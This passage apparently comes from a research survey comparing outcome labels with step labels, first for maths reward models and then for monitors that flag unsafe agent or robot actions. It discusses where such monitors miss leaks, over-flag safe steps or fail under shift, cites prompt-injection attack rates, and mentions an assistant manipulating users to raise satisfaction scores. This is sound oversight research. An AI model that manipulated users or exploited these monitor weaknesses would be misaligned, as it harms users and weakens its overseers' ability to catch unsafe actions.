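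There is also evidence that TRACES does not rely only on shortcuts. ATBench contains safe and unsafe variants of the same scenarios, so the user's request alone should not predict the label well. TRACES trained on ATBench also kept high recall and a competitive F1 on ASSEBench without retraining, which would be surprising if it had learned only quirks of one simulator. However, its EAUPC fell, and cues such as payments and passwords would also carry over to the new dataset. The scores may also be useful for training. Li and colleagues used them to choose between candidate actions when fine-tuning a small agent, and the share of its next actions that GPT-5.2 judged unsafe fell from 22% to 18%. They sampled at most 200 prefixes, so the drop is at most eight actions.

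Checking whether the warnings come at the right time would require knowing when each unsafe run became unsafe. *DriftNet* (2026) notes that ATBench has no step labels to show this. *StepSafe* found the same information missing from the public benchmarks and used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to add it. The model read each complete run, kept the released verdict and, for unsafe runs, located the first observable signal, the boundary after which the agent should stop, and the last action at which someone could still have prevented the harm. If the model could not support a run's verdict, *StepSafe* kept the run in the classification test but not in the timing test. With these positions labeled, an alarm at step 6 of the checkout run would count as timely only if the first signal had appeared by then. An expert would still need to check a sample of the labels, because they would come from a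 model that had been given the verdict.

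## Outcome labels and step labels in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have compared whole-run and step labels for longer in mathematics than in any other field. In mathematics, an episode is a written solution and a step is one line of working. Maths problems come with an answer key, so a script can label millions of solutions right or wrong at almost no cost. Training on these labels is called *outcome supervision*, and training on labels for individual lines is called *process supervision*. Both are usually used to train a *reward model*, which scores solutions so that a developer can pick the best of several or reward another model for producing good ones.

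### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome labels and step labels in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a mistake, as judged by human annotators.

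In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model calculates that he uses 6 masks a day, writes "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies to get 12. The answer is right, so the outcome label is "correct".

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
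|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Reward model, outcome labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Reward model, outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Reward model, step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from answers alone gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but much higher trace error. The trace figures are noisy. The 19.8% trace error would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

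Most of the gap in trace error comes from imitating human solutions, which is a form of process supervision without step labels. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the labels, and they differ by less than a point on both measures. The step-labelled reward model was trained with human labels on only 1,560 solutions, but it started from the parameters of the outcome-trained model, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

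Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome-based reward model by copying each solution's outcome label to every step. Yet its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that the model learned to check the steps because recognising a sound step is easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong working seldom leads to the right answer.

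### Choosing one solution out of hundreds

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more labels. Their annotators labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to create a dataset called PRM800K. The training labels stop at the first wrong step, which keeps the comparison simple. Both kinds of label indicate that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but step labels also show where the mistake is.

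*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested reward models by *best-of-N* selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model picks one, and a script checks its answer. On 234 questions from recent American exams, with 100 solutions each, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the step labels were mostly for wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly.

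A second experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three reward models on the same solutions, each with different labels:

- step labels from their large step-trained reward model,
- labels for whole solutions from the same large model,
- labels for whole solutions from the answer key.

In best-of-500 selection, step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every data size. A model produced the step labels because human labels would have cost too much at this scale, so the result applies to step labels that contain that model's mistakes.

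The large model's labels for whole solutions also beat the answer key's. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the answer key marking solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. They say it is unclear which set of labels is the fairer baseline, because MATH arguably exaggerates this weakness of answer checking. For safety data, a verdict from someone who has read the run is closer to the large model's labels than to the answer key's. Step labels also beat the large model's whole-solution labels, so some of their advantage comes from knowing where the mistake is.

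Lightman and colleagues attribute that advantage to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which step caused a bad result. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that one more attempt is wrong adds little information. Likewise, labeling a long agent run as unsafe adds little when nearly all such runs are unsafe.

The results of Lightman and colleagues need not conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had few step labels and many outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues point out that, on their own scaling curves, a few step labels perform about as well as many outcome labels. The choice of solutions to label also matters. In a simulation with the large model as annotator, step labels were about 2.6 times as data-efficient when the solutions chosen were mostly convincing wrong ones as when they were chosen at random.

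### Step labels from sampled completions

Researchers can also use an answer key to produce step labels without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give a language model (the "completer") the solution up to that step and have it finish the solution eight times. The *soft label* is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is "good" if at least one completion reaches it. These labels are often called rollout labels or Monte Carlo estimates.

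Take an invented problem. A box holds 6 pens, and Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left? The answer is 19, but a model writes the following solution:

| Step | Correct completions, of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She buys 4 × 6 = 24 pens. | 8 | 1 | good |
| 2. She has 24 − 5 = 18 pens left. | 1 | 0.125 | good |
| 3. The answer is 18. | 0 | 0 | bad |

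The subtraction in step 2 is wrong, but one completion noticed and corrected it, so the hard label puts the error at step 3. The opposite mistake is also possible. A sound step in a difficult problem gets the label "bad" if the completer is too weak to finish the problem in any of its eight attempts. If each completion succeeds independently with the same probability, the hard label comes out as follows:

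| Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance that the hard label is "good" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | over 99% |

If the completer repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, more than half of such steps get the label "good". If it reaches the correct answer from a sound step only 5% of the time, about two thirds of such steps get the label "bad". Sampling more completions makes the second error less common but the first more common. With 64 completions, a wrong step that the completer repairs 1% of the time gets the label "good" 47% of the time.

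Even so, the labels were useful for picking solutions. Wang and colleagues generated 256 solutions per problem with the open model LLaMA2-70B. A reward model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for one trained on outcome labels. On the easier GSM8K, the figures were 93.2% and 91.8%. The method saves human work but needs a lot of computing, because labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions and they labelled about 440,000 solutions.

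### Human, model and rollout labels compared

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares reward models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on rollout labels, a model judge's labels and human labels. The team tested each reward model on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step with the share of correct solutions that it passes.

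| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | GSM8K, F1 | MATH, F1 | OlympiadBench, F1 | Omni-MATH, F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
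| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On best-of-8 selection, all four reward models score within 1.6 points of one another, and none beats a majority vote, which scores 66.2. Their scores for finding errors differ by as much as 27.6 points, and the models rank in a different order. The model trained on Qwen's rollout labels has the best selection score, but the one trained on human labels is by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much training data.

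Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that best-of-8 grades only the final answer, and models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. A reward model that scores such solutions highly does well on best-of-8, while one that correctly marks them down gets no credit for doing so. They also found that many existing step-level reward models give their lowest score to the final-answer step unusually often, which suggests that these models have shifted back towards judging the outcome.

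Qwen's rollout labels give the highest F1 on GSM8K but fall far behind on the two hardest sets. The model trained on them passes 91.2% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 54.4% on Omni-MATH. This would be expected if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, and the resulting labels trained the reward model to reject difficult but correct work.

Rollouts and the model judge can be compared fairly directly, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels are harder to compare because they cover different solutions, written by another company's model and mostly chosen for being convincingly wrong. Their ten-point lead over the model judge may therefore come partly from better training examples rather than more accurate labels.

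Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge located the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this data found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones.

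Later in 2025, *SCAN* still listed the noise in rollout labels and the computation they require as the two main problems to solve. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels directly as training targets, on the grounds that an estimate near 0.5 is uncertain and should have less influence. But if 500 of 1,000 completions succeed, the estimate is precise, and the step may be sound but hard to continue from. Rollouts measure the chance of future success, which Zhang and colleagues say a *value model* predicts, whereas a reward model judges whether the current step is correct.

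### Step scores from final answers alone

*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling eight completions per step by training a verifier to predict, from each prefix of a solution, whether the final answer will be correct. It then labels steps by the relative change in the verifier's confidence, (f′ − f) / f, where f is the confidence before a step and f′ is the confidence after it. If the confidence falls by half or more, it labels that step and all later steps as wrong.

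For example, if the verifier's confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.30, the first change is −11% and the second is −63%, so the rule places the error at the second change. A drop from 0.10 to 0.04 is a similar change, at −60%, even though confidence was already low, so the rule may flag too many steps in hard problems.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equals sign don't match. At the 50% threshold, precision was 85% and recall was 90%. Raising the threshold to 90% raised precision to 94% and lowered recall to 80%. These are good results from outcome labels alone, but calculation errors are the easiest kind to define and probably among the easiest to notice. The test provides little evidence about how well the rule finds other errors, such as solving the wrong equation correctly.

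SCAN describes an even more direct approach, which trains only on labels for whole responses and relies on the fact that a tuned language model is also an implicit reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the tuned model assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the reward splits into one score per step. If tuning reduces a step's probability from 0.10 to 0.02, the step scores β · log 0.2, or about −1.6β.

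These *implicit step rewards* need no extra labels, but the training data constrains only their sum.

### What learning theory guarantees

The oldest results on how many episode labels it takes to make up for missing step labels come from multiple-instance learning. They rely on the any-step rule, which in mathematics means that an episode is wrong if any of its steps is wrong.

Suppose a learner draws one step at random from each episode and gives it the episode's label. As with copying the label to every step, only harmless steps can get the wrong label. If an episode has T steps and each is independently unsafe with probability p, a harmless step gets the wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(T − 1). This probability is the same for every harmless step, so the labels contain *one-sided random noise*, which many standard algorithms can handle. Blum and Kalai proved in *A Note on Learning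 from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998) that, when steps are independent, any class of rules learnable under such noise is also learnable from episode labels.

Learnable does not mean cheap, however. A kind of step is cleared of suspicion once it appears in a safe episode, and the number of appearances this takes rises steeply with length. For p = 0.02:

| Steps per episode | Harmless steps with the wrong label | Appearances needed for a 95% chance of clearing a harmless step |
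|---|---|---|
| 24 | 37% | 4 |
| 100 | 86% | 21 |
| 300 | 99.8% | about 1,260 |

An expert could clear the same step with one correct label.

Without independence, the guarantee fails. If agents open private notes only in runs where they go on to leak them, opening the notes never appears in a safe run, so no number of episode labels can show that opening them is harmless in itself. Finding a good rule can also become computationally hard. *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 1998) showed that when the instances in a bag may depend on one another, learning even simple box-shaped rules is as hard as learning arbitrary "or" combinations of "and" conditions, for which no efficient general method is known. Steps in a mathematical solution depend strongly on one another, because a wrong number carries its error into every line that uses it.

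A more recent theorem is more favourable to outcome labels, but it answers a different question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much data it takes to train a good agent. An old agent produces |D| runs of H steps each. Every step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only each run's total. It chooses step rewards whose sums fit those totals as closely as possible and uses them to estimate how well a new agent π would do. If J(π) is the new agent's true average total and Ĵ(π) is the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

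|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / |D|)

Here R is the set of reward functions that the learner considers, which must include the true one. The *coverage* coefficient C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new agent reaches that situation and takes that action to how often the old agent did. Jia and colleagues conclude that if C is bounded, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in H.

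The result is surprising because C compares single steps instead of whole runs. Suppose the old agent picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new agent always picks the first. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the new agent takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, so C = 2. Comparing whole runs would give a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million.

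This benefit largely disappears if the situation includes the full history, since each history is then as rare as the run that produced it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that generate text token by token. The same is true of agents whose steps can be judged only given the prefix. Judging steps by their prefix helps the any-step rule hold but makes coverage much harder.

The theorem guarantees a good estimate of an agent's total reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner can identify a bad step. Suppose the old agent always emails the private notes after opening them. A learner could assign the whole penalty to opening the notes or to emailing them, and either choice would fit every total perfectly. Either would also give the right estimate for any new agent that always does both. The two choices would give different estimates for an agent that opens the notes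 and stops there, but the old runs contain no such case, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that agent.

The theorem also assumes that the label is a sum over steps, but under the any-step rule it is a maximum. The sum and the maximum are equal only if no run contains more than one unsafe step.

Jia and colleagues also examine rollout scores as step rewards. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate a step's *Q-value*, the chance of success after that step. The step's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the chance of success before the step. Jia and colleagues prove that an agent trained to maximise total advantage learns the best policy, while one trained to maximise total Q-value may not.

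For example, an agent can start with step A or step B, and the completer picks each equally often. After A, success is 90% likely whatever follows. After B, the completer succeeds half the time, but the best next step makes success certain. The completer's chance of success from the start is therefore 70%.

| Route | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
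| A, then any step | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| B, then the best step | 100% | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

Q-values give a higher score to A, the worse route, because they reward the agent at every step for being in a promising position. Advantages give B the higher score. AutoPSV's confidence changes are similar to advantages because both compare the chance of success before and after a step.

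### A claimed advantage for step labels

Guo (2026), in the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that training a verifier takes about n / ln n times as many labelled examples with outcome labels as with step labels. The verifier decides whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. The claim applies to models that can produce the same answers through different intermediate steps, which includes nearly all practical models.

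For 20 steps, the formula gives 20 / ln 20 = 6.7. This figure is computed, although one remark in the thesis describes it as measured. Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 ± 0.3 on MATH solutions averaging 14.3 steps, at a verifier error of 15%. For that length, the formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after adjusting for errors in the step labels. The measurement is consistent with the formula, but data at a single average length can't confirm how the ratio changes with the number of steps, n, and n / 3 would fit just as well.

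The printed proof doesn't establish the formula either. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit on the error with outcome labels. For a given target error, both limits imply a number of examples roughly proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors, so dividing one by the other doesn't produce n / ln n. The longer proof in the appendix gives sample sizes at which outcome labels would need fewer examples than step labels. The formula is therefore best read as a conjecture supported by one measurement.

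Even if it is correct, it doesn't contradict the result of Jia and colleagues, as Guo also points out. Their result allows for polynomial factors in length, and n / ln n is smaller than n. In their bound, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, which is 8,000 at 20 steps, while n / ln n is only 6.7. The two results also concern different tasks, one training an agent and the other training a verifier. Neither result gives the number of episode labels needed to locate a bad step.

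### Without an answer key

Outcome labels take little effort in mathematics because answer keys are easy to obtain. Lightman and colleagues observe that without a key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, so both kinds of label take a human about the same effort. Much the same is true of careful safety verdicts. On the reading times assumed earlier, naming the faulty step takes 1.4 times as long as a careful verdict and 3.5 times as long as a quick one. If the ratio of 4.8 that Guo measured held for agent runs, labelling the faulty step would be the better use of time for training a verifier in either case. That is a large assumption, since the ratio comes from one maths dataset.

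Outcome-trained models may also be worse at judging steps outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and step supervision to agree more closely in maths than elsewhere, because wrong steps in maths usually lead to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the result. An assistant that manipulates its users may raise their reported satisfaction, so a reward model trained on satisfaction could learn to score manipulation highly. A verdict from someone who reads the conversation would reduce this problem if they recognise the manipulation.

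Rollouts could be used to label steps in agent safety data, though the labels would have different errors. In the calendar run, a project would restart the agent after each step, let it finish eight times in a sandbox, and have a judge label each completed run safe or unsafe. Every completion from after step 5 contains the leak, because the salary notes have already gone to the supplier and the agent can't undo that. In mathematics, wrong steps get labelled "good" mainly because the completer repairs the error, which can't happen here.

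The judge's errors can then make the labels wrong. If the judge misses the leak in 5% of completions, independently, it will pass at least one of the eight 34% of the time, and step 5 will get the hard label "good". Harmless steps can also get the label "bad" if the agent often acts unsafely later. With 100 steps still to run and a 2% risk at each, all eight completions are unsafe 32% of the time. Using 32 completions reduces that chance to about 1%, but it raises the chance that the judge passes at least one leaking run from 34% to 81%. A soft label avoids this trade-off, since the share of completions judged safe after step 5 would stay near 5% however many the project ran. The project would then look for the step at which that share falls sharply, and an expert could check a sample of those steps against the runs.

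## Monitors trained on episode labels against monitors trained on step labels

Several experiments in mathematics trained the same kind of model on each kind of label. Such experiments are rare for systems that take actions. The most complete one is *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025), which trained small monitors to decide when a robot arm should stop and ask a person for help. It trained one monitor on step labels and the other on episode labels, then tested each on both kinds.

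### A robot that asks for help

The arm works in a toy kitchen and is controlled by π0-FAST, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the model processes the current images and outputs a short movement as a string of tokens, which the arm then carries out. The monitors receive only four numbers for each token, which describe the model's uncertainty, such as how improbable the chosen token was according to the model.

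| Set | Runs | Conditions | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 160 | Four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink | 45% |
| Shifted | 469 | The same tasks with new object positions and unfamiliar objects | 63% |
| Simulated | 500 | Different tasks in a simulator, with a separately tuned π0-FAST | about 42% |

(The failure rates follow from the published precision and accuracy figures.)

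An annotator labeled steps by looking at the camera image and the chosen action, and marked a step "needs help" if the action did not contribute to progress on the task. The episode label was "success" if the robot finished within the allowed number of steps and "failure" otherwise. The episode-trained monitor used the any-step rule, with "needs help" in place of "unsafe", and pooled its step scores by log-sum-exp with λ = 6.

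Karli and colleagues tested the monitors with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the runs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested once. The monitors tested on the shifted runs were trained only on runs from the original conditions. The table gives F1 scores and includes a monitor that flags everything for comparison.

| Tested on | Step-trained | Episode-trained | Flags everything |
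|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels, in distribution | 0.78 | 0.29 | about 0.44 |
| Step labels, shifted | 0.53 | 0.17 | about 0.60 |
| Episode labels, in distribution | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Episode labels, shifted | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On in-distribution step labels, the episode-trained monitor has much lower recall than the step-trained monitor (0.19 against 0.78) but slightly higher precision (0.85 against 0.80). In failed runs, which last about 15 steps, it asks for help 1.6 times on average, while the step-trained monitor asks 7.1 times. If about seven steps in a failed run need help, as the step-trained monitor's average suggests, then a monitor that asked for help at just one of them in every failed run would satisfy the any-step rule perfectly and still have a step recall of 14%. Much of the gap in recall is therefore expected from pooling by a near-maximum.

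The two monitors also make different errors, even though they tie on in-distribution episode labels. The step-trained monitor flags 96% of failed runs and about 44% of successful ones, while the episode-trained monitor flags 73% and about 11%. If failures were as rare as rogue runs in StepShield's test set (8.1%), precision would be about 16% for the step-trained monitor and 38% for the episode-trained one. Someone who wants to avoid interrupting successful runs might therefore prefer the episode-trained monitor, whose labels are also cheaper.

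However, the episode-trained monitor is slower. In failed runs, it raises its first alarm at step 7.9 on average, compared with step 5.6 for the step-trained monitor. The true delay may be longer because these averages exclude failed runs with no alarm. Karli and colleagues observed that the step-trained monitor often reacts when the gripper starts to drift away from the object, while the episode-trained one reacts only to stronger and more sustained uncertainty, sometimes after progress has already stalled.

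Under distribution shift, the step-trained monitor still outperforms the episode-trained one, but neither achieves a higher step-level F1 than flagging every step. The step-trained monitor's predictions are still somewhat informative, with an accuracy of 69% compared with about 57% for never flagging.

### More data, and a new setting

Karli and colleagues then merged the two real-world sets and repeated the ten-fold test on all 629 runs. The step-trained monitor's F1 on step labels was 0.73, down from 0.78, and they conclude that label quality mattered more than dataset size. But 0.78 is the wrong baseline, because three quarters of the merged test runs are shifted runs, which are harder. A fairer baseline is the average of the earlier accuracies, weighted by the number of runs.

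| Monitor | Tested on | Average of earlier accuracies | Accuracy on merged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-trained | Step labels | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| Step-trained | Episode labels | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Episode-trained | Step labels | 63.5% | 65.6% |
| Episode-trained | Episode labels | 70.6% | 75.8% |

In this comparison, more varied data improved both monitors, mostly at predicting the kind of label each was trained on. Quadrupling the number of episode labels barely improved how well the episode-trained monitor judged individual steps.

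The simulated runs test transfer to new tasks and a new version of the robot's model, using only episode labels. Monitors trained on the original 160 runs had an F1 of 0.51 with step labels and 0.20 with episode labels. Training on the merged set raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.47. Karli and colleagues conclude that step-trained monitors transfer more robustly, without new annotation. That conclusion is fair for the two transferred monitors, though the scores vary a lot between folds.

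A third monitor, trained on episode labels from the simulator, reached 0.92. So episode labels from the setting where the monitor will work beat step labels from elsewhere by a wide margin. Simulator outcomes are also easy to collect, because a script can usually check them. This test has no step labels, so it doesn't measure whether the third monitor raises alarms at the right steps.

### What the robot comparison can show

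A step label is an expert's judgement about whether one action makes progress, while an episode label records whether the whole task failed. If a robot wastes three steps and still succeeds, the annotator marks those steps, but a monitor trained on episode labels learns that none of them needed help. Some of that monitor's low recall on step labels therefore comes from a different definition of needing help. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that their step labels are subjective and potentially noisy, but a monitor trained on such labels also has an advantage when the test labels follow the same annotation convention.

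The two monitors were also trained on unequal numbers of labels. Each ten-fold split of the first set has 144 training runs, which gives roughly 2,160 step judgements for the step-level monitor and 144 outcomes for the episode-level monitor. Comparing labels on the same runs makes sense when runs are scarce, as they are when a person has to reset a real kitchen after each one. Software agents can produce thousands of runs, so for them it would be fairer to compare monitors trained with the same amount of annotation, which *INSIGHT* does not do.

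Lowering the episode-trained monitor's alarm threshold might recover some recall, since its precision is high enough to give some up. But Karli and colleagues compare the monitors at only one operating point each, much as in the TRACES ablation. Without a curve over thresholds, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.29 and 0.78 would close. I expect a good part of it to remain, given the delay in the first alarm, and choosing a better threshold would still require some step labels.

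Help-seeking is also only partly about safety. An idle robot needs help but puts nobody in danger. A robot that confidently sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the carrot is making progress, so under the step rule it doesn't need help, and a monitor based only on uncertainty may miss the problem. Such a monitor might also have missed the agent that emailed the salary notes to the wrong Anna, since that agent could have been just as confident.

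### Agent monitors on whole runs and on single actions

The nearest equivalent for software agents is an incidental comparison in a benchmark table from *StepGuard*. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced a monitor, trained on synthetic runs, that judges each run as a whole and names the risk source, failure mode and harm. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still judges whole runs. *StepGuard* tested a 4-billion-parameter version of the original AgentDoG alongside Qwen3-4B, the general model it was built from. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows *StepGuard*'s own monitor, also built from Qwen3-4B.

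| Test set | Judged unit | Qwen3-4B | AgentDoG | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Whole run | 32.3 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| R-Judge | Whole run | 72.9 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| ASSEBench, security part | Whole run | 84.8 | 74.5 | 89.1 |
| TS-Bench, AgentDojo part | Single action | 72.6 | 55.6 | 93.0 |
| TS-Bench, AgentHarm part | Single action | 65.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

On average, AgentDoG gained 14.5 points over its base model on whole runs and lost about 8 on single actions. Despite the average gain on whole runs, it scored below its base model on ASSEBench. The F1 loss on single actions comes entirely from the AgentDojo part. Accuracy on single actions fell much further, from 79.3% to 52.5%, because AgentDoG catches 98.8% of unsafe actions but also flags 73.5% of safe ones.

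The loss in F1 is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. A second table pools the two single-action sets and gives the base model an F1 of 35.8, which is impossible if it scored 72.6 and 65.9 on the separate sets. AgentDoG's pooled F1 of 58.6 would be a gain over 35.8. Its accuracy falls on either set of numbers, so the finding that it raises many false alarms is better supported than the loss in F1.

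AgentDoG tended to flag steps that were safe, whereas the episode-trained robot monitor missed most of the steps it should have flagged. Training on episode labels evidently doesn't bias monitors in one consistent direction. The robot monitor scored steps separately and needed only one high score per failed run. AgentDoG was trained to judge finished runs but tested on unfinished ones. If the prefix contains a malicious instruction and the proposed action ignores it, a model trained to judge everything it is shown may flag the action anyway. *StepGuard* ran specialised monitors with their own official prompts, so the result reflects AgentDoG's prompt as well as its training labels.

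The labels may contribute too. *DriftNet* points out that AgentDoG labels a run safe when the agent resisted an injected instruction, the same label it gives a run with no attack. The label is correct about the agent's conduct, but it doesn't identify for the monitor the step at which the agent could have followed the instruction and didn't.

### Step labels from branching runs

*StepGuard* gets its step labels from StepGen, a data generator that deliberately inserts an unsafe action. A language model plans a task with exactly one such action and plays it out in a simulated environment. StepGen then returns to the point just before that action and generates two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The data also includes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools.

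In the unsafe branch of the calendar example, the agent would email the notes to Anna Bergman. In one safe branch it would decline to send them, and in the other it would email Anna Berg the new time with nothing attached. All three branches share steps 1 to 4, including the request, the open notes and the two Annas in the address book, so a monitor can only distinguish them by step 5. Judging by the situation alone, a shortcut that episode labels leave open, therefore does not work on these branches.

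In the batch for which the paper gives figures, 5,048 of 5,250 generated groups passed the format checks, but only 1,630 (31%) also passed a quality review, and the rest were discarded. The same model, GLM-5.1, planned the runs, acted in them, labelled the steps and reviewed the result, so the review could miss the same errors as the labelling. People checked 100 runs from an unrelated dataset, on which StepGuard was 82% accurate and AgentDoG 57%, but this measured the finished monitor's accuracy on whole runs, not the accuracy of the training labels.

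One ablation is close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of label. Adding labels on intermediate prefixes, while keeping the number of training examples fixed, raised average accuracy on the three whole-run test sets from 80.4% to 83.8% and F1 from 82.0 to 83.4. Step-level labels helped a little even on these whole-run tests, where episode labels should be strongest. StepGuard's much larger lead over AgentDoG is harder to attribute to the labels, because the two also differ in their training runs, their prompts and a second training stage that balances errors on safe and unsafe cases.

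Step labels did not remove the shortcut entirely. Of StepGuard's 307 false alarms across the five test sets, 69% were either harmless uses of sensitive tools (134) or suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely (79).

As a live guard, StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the agent's useful work. On AgentHarm, where the user's own requests are malicious, it lowered the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

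### Can outcome labels teach when to intervene?

*StepSafe* makes the strongest claim for step labels. It argues that outcome labels cannot teach a monitor when to intervene, because they record whether a run was unsafe but not when intervention became justified. Before each action, its monitor chooses whether to continue, ask a question or stop. The right choice depends on three positions that GPT-5.6 Luna labelled in unsafe runs: the first sign of risk, the violation and the last chance to prevent harm. In the calendar run, these might fall at steps 3, 5 and 5, so the monitor should ask at steps 3 and 4 and stop at step 5. The label "unsafe" would be the same if they fell at other steps.

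That is true of a single run. Across many runs, episode labels carry some information about timing, since the robot monitor trained on them raised its first alarm about halfway through a failed run. The paper's ablations start from an untrained Qwen3-4B and vary how reinforcement learning assigns credit for a good or bad result, which is a slightly different question from how much step labels improve a monitor. The metric J is recall plus the percentage of safe runs never flagged, minus 100, so a monitor that ignores its input scores 0.

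| Credit assignment | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 64.1% | 28.5 |
| One reward for the whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| A reward per step, compared across the task | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| Credit for later results, compared at the same state | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| A reward per step, compared at the same prefix | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

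With a whole-run reward, a monitor that correctly lets steps 1 and 2 pass loses credit for them if it later misses step 5. Despite this flaw, the whole-run reward produced 11.1 of the 12.7 points that the best method gained, more than plain step-level rewards did. The last method, StepSafe's own, is better at stopping harm in time and has a smaller advantage in J.

None of these monitors learned from episode labels alone. Even the whole-run reward appears to depend on whether the monitor intervened inside the labelled window. The experiment therefore compares ways of using step labels and does not test the claim that outcome labels are not enough to train a monitor.

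More step labels did not help by themselves. Ordinary supervised training on 2,400 selected steps gave a J of 46.2. Training on all 22,000 labelled steps, one example per step, gave 24.5, because 85% of the examples were labelled "continue" and the monitor let 67% of unsafe runs through. Adding StepSafe's reinforcement learning and a second training signal based on the monitor's own false alarms brought J to 53.0. In the same evaluation, StepGuard scored 46.2 and AgentDoG 34.8.

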